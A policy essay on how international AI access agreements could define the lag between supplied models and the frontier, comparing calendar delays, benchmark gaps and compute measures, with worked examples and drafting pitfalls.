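# Defining the capability lag in AI access agreements: calendar time, benchmarks, training compute and effective compute

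## What a lag term has to settle

In an AI access agreement, one state (the recipient) gives up developing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. In return, another state (the supplier), whose companies build such models, promises that the recipient may use them. A supplier will rarely want to hand over its newest model at once, so it promises a model some distance behind the best. The lag term is the clause that sets this distance, such as "nine months behind", "one generation behind" or "five points behind on an agreed test". These terms can describe very different deals, and a deal that looks generous when signed can become a poor one, or the reverse, without either state breaking it.

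### Proposals and practice

The closest published proposal is *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on what the United States could offer other governments. It suggests monitored access to American frontier models in exchange for restraint, and one of its options is to share models "1-3 generations behind" the cutting edge. The essay does not define a generation. By product name, OpenAI's GPT-4 comes two generations after GPT-2. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training compute of GPT-2 at 2 × 10²¹ floating-point operations (FLOP, the elementary arithmetic steps a computer performs) and that of GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, which is 10,000 times as many. If a generation means a tenfold increase in training compute, the two models are four generations apart. A supplier that promises a model "two generations behind" might therefore have to provide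 one with a hundredth of the frontier's training compute by the tenfold definition, or one with a ten-thousandth if the gap is like that between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

The essay also argues that model access may not be enough to secure the largest concession, which is a state giving up its whole advanced AI programme. That state may fear that the US will later abandon the deal and keep the technology. The US might therefore also have to share power, for instance control rights over its most advanced models.

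Other proposals set conditions for access but don't specify a lag. Belfield would let states import advanced chips only if their regulation of frontier AI is certified, and the chips are a key inducement to join. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, describe access to AI systems as a benefit that leading states could tie to compliance with safety protocols, but their summary doesn't specify how old or weak the shared systems may be. Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a slowdown treaty between the US and China. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, all frontier companies would have to open-source their algorithms and provide access to their models, which leaves little lag to negotiate. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) makes no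 proposal but forecasts that the US may keep its strongest systems at home and sell allies versions that are delayed, monitored, limited or revocable, and that close allies will then bargain for shorter delays. The article doesn't give the length of the delays in months.

No agreement in force in early December 2026 appears to contain a lag term. Foreign users' access to American models depends on the US government's permission, which it twice restricted and then restored in 2026. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order lasted 18 days, and Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported after it ended that the department can still withdraw access. While the order was in force, G7 leaders discussed access for "trusted partners", according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan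 to grant access to US AI models*, but the article mentions no delay. The other restriction affected safety testing. The administration had asked developers to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute before release, but it had dropped the request by October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). A November rule from BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, covers remote access to advanced chips and servers, and its announcement sets no lag for models.

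A private understanding about delays could still exist. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that the administration had not released its framework for reviewing models, and that it was unclear whether the framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments.

### The parts of the clause

There is no treaty text to copy, so a drafter has to write the clause from scratch. A minimal version might read: "The supplier shall give the recipient hosted access to a model no more than six months behind the most capable model that its companies have released, and an agreed laboratory shall certify the distance each quarter." Nearly every phrase in it reflects a choice that the parties could have made differently.

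The reference frontier is the model or set of models from which the parties count the lag. In the sample clause, it is the most capable model that the supplier's companies have released. The parties could instead count from the best model in the world, or include models that the supplier's companies use only internally. The choice matters more if frontier development becomes secretive. *Sharing the AI Windfall* observes that models a few generations old might then still be more capable than anything ordinary customers can get. Under the sample clause, the supplier's companies could stop releasing models and keep improving them privately, and the recipient would have no ground for complaint.

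"Hosted access to a model" is a poor description of the service. The model stays on the supplier's computers and the recipient sends it requests, so the supplier can keep changing its performance, tools and availability after delivery, as Chicago Policy Review stresses. The supplier can filter the answers, slow the model down or limit the number of copies that run in parallel, all without changing the model's name. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* warns importing states of rising prices, exporters who throttle supply to keep computing capacity for themselves, and outright cut-off. A lag counted from a release date doesn't measure any of this, so the clause has to name the version, its settings and tools, and a quantity of service.

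The unit in the sample is the month, but the parties could also express the lag in scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as several hundred programming problems with automatic checks. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) mentions a possible agreement under which a newly trained model must score below some level on benchmarks of AI research ability. That is a fixed ceiling rather than a lag, but much of the drafting problem is the same. A capability index gives each model a single number, estimated from its results on many benchmarks. The parties could instead measure what went into the model. Training compute is the number of FLOP in the training run, and a compute generation is an increase by an agreed factor, such as ten. Effective compute multiplies training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date, so a model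 counts as larger if its developers had better methods.

A lag term also has to define when the count starts and ends. It could start at the end of training, first use inside the company, a preview for selected customers, or general release. Governments can influence the intervals between these events. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI gave its GPT-5.6 model a limited preview before release at the US government's request. A supplier will want the count to end when it announces access, while a recipient will want it to end when its ministries and firms can use the model at the agreed volume.

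A lag term also has to settle who measures the lag. The supplier can test every model, including those that nobody outside its companies has seen, while the recipient can test only what it receives or can buy. If the lag is defined by the frontier model's performance or training, the recipient cannot calculate it alone and has little reason to trust the supplier's figure. This is why the sample clause includes a laboratory.

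### Maximum lag and minimum lag

A lag term can set an upper bound, a lower bound or both. A maximum lag is the furthest behind that the supplier may leave the recipient. The recipient wants one because it has given up the means to catch up by itself. Leicht, who writes about middle powers that could not build frontier models in any case, describes how weaker models could harm a state. Its firms could lose to rivals with stronger systems, its administration could struggle with a flood of AI-assisted filings and legal challenges, and its defenders could face attackers who have near-leading models. Leicht expects these contests to be close, so even a modest lag might hurt. Leicht concedes that this is uncertain, but a state that is about to give up its own programme has strong reason to consider the risk.

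A minimum lag is the smallest gap the agreement allows between the supplied model and the frontier, and it protects the supplier's lead. One reason to protect that lead is security, since rivals can copy a frontier model's capabilities or train their own systems on its answers once access is wide. *Sharing the AI Windfall* gives another reason, which is that a country with a secure lead can slow down for safety work with less risk of being overtaken.

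The supplier state benefits from a low measurement of the lag, and the recipient state from a high one. If the agreement sets a maximum lag of nine months and a minimum of three, the supplier must provide a better model when the measured lag is ten months, and may refuse an upgrade that would reduce it to two. The supplier can lower the measured lag by tuning the supplied model to the agreed tests, or by keeping a stronger model out of the reference frontier. The recipient can raise it by testing the supplied model carelessly, with too little time or without its tools, and reporting the poor results.

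The supplier's companies may not share their government's interest here. They depend on worldwide sales, and a company that wants to sell its newest model abroad gains from a high reading, which would allow the sale.

The window between the two bounds also has to be wide enough to include at least one model, because companies release models at intervals. If the bounds are three and nine months and the only candidates are two and ten months behind, the supplier has no model it can lawfully deliver, and the clause must specify which bound to relax.

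### Gap, lag and catch-up time

People who call a country "behind" in AI may mean any of several quantities. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, distinguishes them in a mathematical model of two rival powers, a leader and a follower, that agree to pause frontier development. The definitions also apply to an access agreement if the supplied AI model replaces the follower's.

The capability gap is the difference between two models on a capability scale at one date. Gan writes it as F(t) − F_B(t), where F(t) is the leader's capability at time t and F_B(t) is the follower's. Gan's "calendar lag" is the time since the leader had the follower's present capability. That name is awkward for a treaty because most readers would take it to mean a delay from a dated event, such as a model's public release. It is safer to use "calendar lag" for that delay and call Gan's quantity the "time-equivalent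 lag". Catch-up time is the number of months the leader could halt and still remain ahead.

A small invented example shows how far these can diverge. Suppose the supplier's best model develops as follows on some capability index.

| Month | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the supplier's best model | 100 | 110 | 120 | 140 | 160 |

In month 18 the supplier releases its 140-point model to the public. In month 24 it gives the recipient access to an export version of that model, with filters and slower settings that lower its score to 120.

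- The calendar lag, from public release to the recipient's access, is 24 − 18 = 6 months.
- The capability gap is 160 − 120 = 40 points.
- The frontier stood at 120 in month 12, so the time-equivalent lag is 24 − 12 = 12 months.
- For the catch-up time, suppose that the recipient quits the agreement, the supplier halts, and the recipient can build onward from 120 at two points a month. It draws level after 40 ÷ 2 = 20 months.

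In this example, the supplier could report a lag of six months and the recipient could complain of twelve, and both would be correct. The catch-up figure is the least certain of the four because it depends on which model the recipient's developers start from. If the recipient has had only hosted access, they do not have the 120-point model and may have to start from an older one of their own. If that model scored 100 points, they would need 30 months.

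A recipient concerned about its firms and defences today should look at the capability gap, while a supplier that fears a breakout from the agreement should look at catch-up time. No simple rule converts one into the other, because catch-up time depends on how fast the recipient could develop by itself and how much it could pick up from the leader, which a lag term normally doesn't measure. In Gan's illustrative calibration, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch up with a leader that has halted.

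### Four tests for a definition

The parties have to be able to check a lag term. Gan notes that earlier agreements on nuclear arms, ozone-depleting chemicals and greenhouse gases each relied on terms that the parties could check. For a lag term, the check has to work for the recipient, which sees less than the provider. Anyone can look up a public release date, but the score of an unreleased model, or the number of FLOP in a training run inside a private data centre, is harder to check.

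Almost any measure of the lag can be gamed to some extent by one side or the other, so the useful question is how much doing so would cost. A supplier loses revenue if it delays a commercial release to hold the reference frontier down, but it loses very little if it quietly changes the settings of a hosted model.

A lag term based on a benchmark can stop working when the benchmark saturates, meaning that strong models all score so close to the top that the test no longer separates them. Suppose an agreement allows the supplied model to trail the frontier by at most five points on a test scored out of 100. Once the supplied model scores 96, no frontier model can be more than four points ahead on that test, however much better it is at everything else, so the limit no longer obliges the supplier to do anything.

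The meaning of a lag term can change when progress changes speed. In the invented example, a time-equivalent lag of twelve months came to 20 points in month 12 and 40 points in month 24, because the frontier rose twice as fast in the second year. Fixing the lag in one unit, months or points, lets it vary in the other. Gan shows that even a constant gap in points need not mean a constant catch-up time when the follower's computing power keeps growing. The parties have to decide which of these quantities they most want to hold steady before they choose a unit.

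## Setting the lag in months since release

A clause that counts months from a model's release is attractive mainly because anyone can check it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated November 9, so under a twelve-month lag the recipient is due access to Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2027. Neither state has to run a test, pay a laboratory or look inside a data centre. The clause also doesn't rely on a benchmark that could saturate.

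*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) gives two meanings for a lag of X months in a rule that would make AI companies use older models for their own research. The rule could require the models to be X months old, or to be no more capable than the models the company trained X months ago. Only the first is a calendar rule, since the second is a time-equivalent lag and requires measuring capability. A drafter who wants the simplicity of a calendar rule should specify the age of a named model and avoid "twelve months behind the frontier", which either party can interpret to suit itself.

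### The arithmetic of a fixed delay

Suppose the supplier's companies release a new model every five months, and the supplier must provide each one twelve months after its release. If model A comes out in month 0 and model B in month 5, the recipient gets A in month 12 and B in month 17. A goes from 12 to 17 months old while the recipient waits for B, which is 12 months old when it arrives. The recipient's newest model is therefore between 12 and 17 months old, and 14.5 months old on average. With a delay of L months and T months between releases, its age ranges from L to L + T and averages L + T/2.

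A change in the release rhythm moves the upper end of the range, although the clause stays the same:

| Months between releases | Age of the recipient's newest model, in months | Average age | Newer models already released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 to 14 | 13 | 6 |
| 5 | 12 to 17 | 14.5 | 2 or 3 |
| 9 | 12 to 21 | 16.5 | 1 or 2 |

More frequent releases give the recipient a newer model on average, but they also put more releases between that model and the frontier. The recipient could be better or worse off, depending on how much each release improves capability, which a lag set in months doesn't measure.

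Real release intervals are uneven. Jankowski, in *Cadence ate the eval window*, a personal blog post, dates Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to August 5, 2025 and Opus 4.5 to November 24, 2025, 111 days later. With a twelve-month delay, and counting only the Opus line, a recipient would get Opus 4.1 in August 2026 and still have nothing newer on November 23, when that model would be more than fifteen months old. Jankowski puts the next two Opus releases in February and April 2026. These intervals are shorter, so the recipient's newest model would be at most about 14 or 15 months old before the next one arrived.

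A recipient may want a promise that its newest model will never be more than twelve months old. This cap on age is a much stronger promise than a twelve-month delay. With a release every five months, the supplier would have to hand over each model seven months after its release (12 − 5 = 7), so that it is no more than twelve months old when the recipient gets its successor. If the agreement also sets a minimum lag, the difference between the minimum lag and the age cap must be at least as long as the longest interval between releases. Bounds of three and nine months, for example, work only if the supplier's companies never go more than six months without releasing a new model.

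The number of months also has to be judged against what the recipient could get without an agreement. Leicht's *Cut Off* places fast followers such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek six to nine months behind the frontier. That figure describes capability, not release dates, so it is only roughly comparable to a lag set in months since release. Still, a state that can use such models freely gains little from a promise of American models that are 12 to 17 months old, unless they come with better service or security.

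### The starting event

The four events at which the count could start differ in who can date them and in what can go wrong.

| Starting event | Who can date it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| End of training | The company, or an auditor with access | A training run has no single obvious end |
| First internal use | The company, or an auditor with access | Use spreads gradually from testing to ordinary work |
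| Restricted preview | The company and its selected customers | The customers may have to keep it confidential |
| General release | Anyone | The company can postpone it |

Anthropic's Mythos models show how much the choice of release date can matter. The company began a strictly limited rollout of Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that on June 9 the company released Fable 5, its first model of that class for general use. With a twelve-month lag, access would be due in early April 2027 if the preview counts and on June 9, 2027 if only general release does. The parties could also dispute whether there was one model or two. Axios describes Fable 5 as a public version of the model that Anthropic had first held back, while the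 DeepLearning.AI article calls it an update. A supplier would prefer to call it an update, since an update can have its own, later release date.

An earlier starting event requires more inspection. Training produces a series of checkpoints, saved copies of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and the company may keep training after it starts using one of them. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes making companies test each model for a fixed period before they use it internally. The period could start from the first checkpoint, the final one, or one sufficiently similar to the model the company ends up using. annawang prefers to start it when the company files a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights, with an auditor. The auditor can later use the hash to confirm which model the company is running.

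An access agreement could use the same device, but the supplier's companies would rather file late, because filing would start the countdown to a handover. Under annawang's rule, a company has reason to file early, because it can't use the model until the period has run. The parties to an access agreement would therefore have to forbid any use of a checkpoint, apart from safety testing, until the auditor has its hash, and they would need a way to check that companies comply. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that even a simple delay on internal use requires audited records of what a company's computers are doing, since the company could otherwise break the rule on unmonitored machines.

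### Anthropic's 14-day rule

Anthropic already applies a calendar rule to itself. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on improving later ones. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better successors. It starts "after training each model that advances the frontier of capabilities". Häggström (2026) quotes the rule in full in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, and thinks the wait is far too short.

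The rule has most of what a lag term needs: a starting event, a class of models, a blocked use and a number of days. But it leaves open which checkpoint marks the end of training, and Anthropic decides whether a model advances the frontier. That may be enough for a voluntary experiment, but a state that has given up its own AI programme would need firmer terms. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) counts the experiment among first steps that the company hopes to formalize. Amodei also wants a law that makes all frontier companies wait, initially for 60 to 90 days (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*).

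annawang's proposal offers a stricter way to decide which models fall under such a rule. A whole model family comes under it once any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, and a company that wrongly claims an exemption pays a penalty. But "substantially more capable" brings back the testing that a calendar rule was supposed to avoid. An access agreement can do without it by covering every model that the companies put on sale.

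Forecasters have estimated how much such waits would delay AI development. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a model by the AI Futures Project and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives median delays of about two weeks for the full automation of AI research and four weeks for that of nearly all white-collar work, if the company kept to the wait throughout. These figures rest on uncertain assumptions about how AI speeds up its own development. Gould and Bostock's explanation for the small effect is more useful to a drafter. During the wait, researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. A recipient would do the same, so the harm from a delay depends on how much better the awaited model is than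 the one the recipient already has.

### Postponed releases and long previews

If the count starts at general release, the simplest way to lengthen the lag is to postpone the release. Competition discourages this, because a company that held back a finished model to disadvantage a treaty partner would lose customers to its rivals. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Competition no longer protects the treaty partner if the supplier's government makes all its companies wait together.

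A company can also stop releasing models for good reasons. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Suppose that Anthropic is the only company covered by an agreement with a twelve-month delay, and that the pause lasts until the end of May 2027. The recipient still gets Fable 5.2 in November 2027, so it notices nothing for the first year. The next model arrives at the end of May 2028 at the earliest, which leaves the recipient with nothing newer than Fable 5.2 for more than six months. This follows from the clause as written, whatever the motive for the pause. The delay in training from November to January, which Amodei announced at the same time, could affect the recipient in the same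 way.

To deal with a pause in releases, the agreement can provide that if the supplier's companies release no new model for nine months, their latest released model becomes due immediately. In the example, if a pause were still in force on August 9, 2027, the recipient would get Fable 5.2 that day instead of in November. The supplier would give up three months of delay on a model that it is already selling to everybody else. The rule doesn't cover models that the companies use only internally, and no rule that measures the lag from release can.

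A long restricted preview is a cheaper way to delay the release date, because the company can earn money from selected customers in the meantime. Access can also be restricted when a model isn't labelled a preview. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* noted that when Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June, the model was no longer "in preview", but only select partners could use it. Leicht expects such staged access to become normal. In Leicht's scenario, American security agencies get a new model first, followed by trusted defenders and then vetted firms. Everyone else gets unrestricted access only when the next generation has entered the same pipeline. If a recipient's twelve months began at that last stage, the recipient would be more than a full generation behind when it received the model.

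To prevent this, the parties can start the count at general release or 90 days after the first use by an organisation outside the company, whichever comes first. For Mythos Preview, the 90 days would have ended in early July 2026, so the release of Fable 5 in June would have started the count. If a model is never released beyond select partners, the count would still start after 90 days. The supplier can reasonably object if this forces it to hand over a dangerous model without safeguards, but it would still have a year to build them.

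Both triggers need definitions that don't depend on how the company uses the terms. "General release" could mean that any business in the supplier state can use the model at the list price after an ordinary identity check. "First use by an outside organisation" should exclude use by government testers and independent safety evaluators. Otherwise a recipient could claim that the count started when an evaluator first used the model, and the supplier's companies would have a reason to keep evaluators out.

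### The models that count

A public release on a known date can still leave it unclear what the company released. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations that want Mythos for cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply. If "model" in the lag term means the weights, the release of Fable on November 9 also started the lag period for Mythos, and the recipient can ask for both a year later. If it means the product, the recipient is entitled to Fable and may never get Mythos.

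For most work this makes little difference. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company's product page, reports scores of 74.6% and 75.3% for the two versions on a test of scientific research. The difference matters most in the fields where a state may need the help for its defence. Anthropic's safeguards flag many cybersecurity and biology queries and send them to less capable models. By default, in most applications, the cybersecurity queries go to Opus 4.8 and the biology queries to Opus 5. A recipient with Fable 5.2 would therefore get some answers from older models, and its lag on those questions would be longer than the release date suggests.

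The parties can resolve the ambiguity by listing each combination of weights and access rules separately, with its own date. For example, the recipient's cyber defence agency might get Mythos on the terms that apply to organisations in the supplier state, while the recipient's ordinary firms get Fable.

Version numbers can also understate how much a model has improved. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, followed by Fable 5.1 and, by November, Fable 5.2. According to the company's figures, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test, up from 32.4% for Fable 5.1. The score rose from 27.6% to 64.9% on a robotics simulation, but only from 61.5% to 66.1% on one knowledge-work test.

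A supplier could exploit loose wording about versions. It could count from the date of the "current version", so that every update restarts the twelve months. If it released an update every two or three months, nothing would ever fall due. Where the agreement caps the age of the supplied model, the supplier could retrain an old model slightly, give it a new number and present it as one month old. It could also improve a model a great deal but keep the old name, so that no new count begins. The recipient can exploit the same wording by arguing that a major new model is only an update of one whose twelve months have already passed.

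A register of models solves most of these problems. The supplier records a hash and a permanent date for every set of weights that its companies offer to customers, and any change to the weights creates a new entry. The recipient may choose any entry that is at least twelve months old, so a relabelled old model can't take the place of a better one. The register works less well with a cap on age, because a slightly retrained model would get a new hash and date. A fixed delay for each model is therefore safer than a cap, although it promises the recipient less.

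The parties also have to decide which companies' models go on the register. If three companies each release a model every five months, at evenly spaced dates, a new one appears about every seven weeks, and the recipient's newest model is between 12 and just under 14 months old. A pause in releases at one company then adds less to that age. But the newest model may not be the best, and a supplier that could pick the company might pick the weakest, so the recipient should choose here too.

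### The service owed on the due date

A supplier can deliver the right model on the due date but restrict it to slower or weaker settings. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 at two speeds, and the fast mode produces text up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price. The company also offers effort settings that control how much work the model does on a task, and most of its published scores come from the highest setting. A recipient limited to the slow mode at low effort has received Fable 5.2 on time but may get results well below the published ones.

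Removed functions are harder to notice. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5, at its launch in June, silently passed some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model. Anthropic had disclosed this in the model's system card, a long document about safety, and promised more transparency after researchers complained. An access agreement might include a block on AI development, since the recipient has promised not to build frontier models. A hidden block is still a bad precedent, because the recipient can't tell whether it's one it agreed to.

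The best response to both problems is to require parity. The supplier must give the recipient the same settings, speed, tools and safeguards that its domestic customers had when the model was on general sale, apart from exceptions that the parties list in an annex. It must also attach a notice to every answer that comes from a substitute model. An auditor can check parity by sending identical requests through a domestic account and the recipient's account. The calendar clause then requires some testing, but the auditor only has to check whether the two services match, not measure how capable either one is.

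Serving a frontier model takes a lot of computing power, and Leicht points out that leading developers repeatedly run short of it. The recipient should therefore secure a monthly quantity of tokens (the pieces of text in which companies measure use) and a minimum rate at busy times. A promise of "reasonable access" is too vague because, as Leicht warns, an exporter can always plead a shortage. Leicht suggests that American allies offer cheap energy to American-run data centres on their territory in return for guaranteed access. Companies that broke the guarantee would lose the power supply to these expensive buildings.

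The clause should also cover price. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, while Fable 5.1 costs $10 and $50. A recipient that paid the launch price for the older model would pay a quarter more than domestic customers pay for the better one. The parties can prevent this by capping the older model's price at the price of the supplier's current equivalent.

### How long the service must last

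A company may retire a model before the recipient is due to get access to it, even without a bad motive. Fable 5.2 is cheaper than its predecessor and up to 30% faster, so most customers have little reason to stay with the old version, and the company could use the chips that run it for something else. Under a twelve-month delay, however, the recipient starts using a model only after other customers have switched to a newer one.

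The supplier has to keep the model running for longer than the lag. In the example with a release every five months, the recipient gets model A in month 12 and model B in month 17. If its ministries and firms need three months to move their systems from A to B, the supplier must run A until month 20. If the agreement doesn't state how long a model must stay available, a supplier could deliver it on the due date and withdraw it a week later.

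If the supplier retires a model early, the clause can require it to provide the next newer one from the same day. Early retirement would then shorten the lag, so a supplier that cares about its lead would keep the old model running. Having a third party hold the weights gives some further protection, but the recipient gets no service from the model until that third party has suitable computers and permission to run it.

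Agreements need a separate rule for interruptions such as the 18-day suspension of Fable 5 in June. The parties can agree that a suspension extends the service period by the number of days lost but does not change the due dates of later models. After an 18-day suspension, the supplier would run model A for 18 days beyond month 20 and still deliver model B in month 17.

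## Setting the lag as a gap on named benchmarks

The parties can limit how much weaker the supplied model may be by capping the difference in scores on tests they name. A lag set in months doesn't limit this. A clause setting a maximum lag might read: "On each of tests A, B and C, the supplied model shall score no more than ten percentage points below the reference frontier, when the agreed laboratory runs both as Annex 1 prescribes." A minimum lag lets the supplier withhold any model that would score within, say, three points of the reference frontier.

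Calculating the gap takes one subtraction per benchmark. Most of the drafting goes into the annex, because a model's score depends heavily on how the laboratory tests it.

### The test conditions

*Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, is a useful template. For each test, it lists the version, the number of questions and repeats, the answer format, the scoring method, whether the model may use tools, and whether the questions are private. An annex needs all of these, plus a limit on computing effort and a rule for refusals.

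Whether the models are tested with tools can determine whether the supplier complies. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search and code execution, according to a summary of the company's tests titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* quotes DeepSeek's own figures of 42.7% and 60.0% for the 0813 version of its V4 Pro model. The gap between the two models is therefore 14.1 points without tools and 4.7 with them, so the supplier would exceed a ten-point limit without tools but meet it with them. Comparing DeepSeek's score with tools to Anthropic's score without them would put DeepSeek ahead.

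The harness, the software that passes tasks to a model and manages its notes and tools, can matter even more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on this test of abstract reasoning with the standard ARC Prize harness. EconoTimes (2026) reports 99.9% for the same model with a "provider adapter". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* cites the higher score and calls the test saturated, though the score with the standard harness leaves plenty of room for improvement.

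Effort settings have a similar effect. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum on its index of nine tests. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that Fable did worse on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0 at its top setting than at the cheaper one below, so requiring the maximum isn't enough. The annex can count each model's best score across all the settings on sale, or give both models the same token budget. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, set budgets of a million tokens, by a weighted count, on two of its tests and half a million on a third.

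Two tests with the same name can contain different questions, which can change the gap between models. Franzen notes that companies ran different tasks under the name CyScenarioBench. Artificial Analysis uses 40 of the 70 physics problems in CritPt v2, leaving out 30 that seven frontier models had solved in every attempt. GPT-6 Astra scores 72% on the 40 and Opus 5.5 scores 61%, a gap of 11 points. If both models also solved the other 30, the gap on the full set would be about six points (11 × 40 ÷ 70).

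The number of questions limits how small a gap a test can detect. With n questions and a success rate of p, the standard error (the typical error due to chance) is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model that solves half the tasks, the standard error is about six percentage points on the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 1.6 points on a test with 1,000 questions. Repeating each task averages out variation between a model's attempts at the same task but doesn't make up for having few tasks. Checking a five-point limit therefore requires a test with many hundreds of questions, or several tests together.

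If another AI model grades the answers, the annex has to name the grader and its version. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) finds that on three of four benchmarks, two AI judges with 30 questions gave more reliable scores than one judge could with any number of questions. Using two judges from different companies would also be fairer than having a company's model grade another of its models, as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 did with Mythos Preview.

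The agreement needs a rule for scoring refusals because an export version may have stricter filters. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, and its standing on various tests fell significantly when testers counted refusals as failures. If the agreement sets a maximum lag, a refusal should count as a failure because the recipient gets no answer, unless the parties have agreed to block the subject.

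The parties also have to say whose score represents the frontier. Six models lead the nine tests in Artificial Analysis' index. If the frontier is defined as the best score on each test, the supplied model is compared with a composite that no company sells. Opus 5.5 led the index in October, but a supplier that provided it immediately would still have broken a ten-point limit, because it trailed the best CritPt score by 11 points. Naming one model as the frontier avoids this problem, but the parties may disagree about which model to name. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts Astra ahead in mathematics and Fable 5.1 ahead in software.

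### How saturation shrinks the gap

Even under perfect test conditions, the meaning of a gap in percentage points changes as models improve. This is easier to see in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model that solves 50% of tasks has odds of 1, and one that solves 95% has odds of 19.

Suppose the stronger of two models always has 14 times the weaker one's odds of success. When the weaker scores 50%, the stronger has odds of 14 and scores 14 ÷ 15, or about 93%. When the weaker scores 95%, the stronger has odds of 14 × 19 = 266 and scores 266 ÷ 267, or 99.6%.

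| Weaker model | Stronger model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.4% | 11.4 |
| 20% | 77.8% | 57.8 |
| 50% | 93.3% | 43.3 |
| 80% | 98.2% | 18.2 |
| 95% | 99.6% | 4.6 |

The difference in ability is the same in every row. The calculation treats all tasks in a test as equally hard. Real tests mix easy and hard tasks, so the gap in scores shrinks more gradually, but it still disappears as both scores approach 100%.

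The gap is also small when a test is too hard for both models. In data from the research group Epoch AI, GPT-4.1 nano beats Llama 4 Scout by 29% to 8% on a set of competition mathematics problems, but only by 1% to 0% on the much harder FrontierMath.

When a benchmark saturates, the supplier benefits whether the agreement sets a maximum or a minimum lag. A maximum lag no longer constrains the supplier once the supplied model scores close to 100%. A minimum lag of ten points would let the supplier refuse every upgrade once the model already supplied scores 95%, because any better model would be less than five points behind the highest possible score.

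The parties could cap the ratio of the models' odds of a correct answer instead of the difference in points. This works in the middle of the scale but becomes unreliable near the top. On a test with 200 questions, a model with two wrong answers has odds of 99 and a model with one wrong answer has odds of 199, so one question roughly doubles the ratio. It is safer to stop using a test once the supplied model passes an agreed score, such as 80%.

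### DeepSeek V4 Pro on two sets of tests

In May 2026 CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with openly available weights. It gives the following scores.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's gap to GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% | 39 |
| PortBench (software, non-public) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% | 34 |
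| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, semi-private) | 79% | 63% | n/a | 46% | 33 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% | 7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% | 6 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% | 5 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% | 3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% | 3 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% | 0 |

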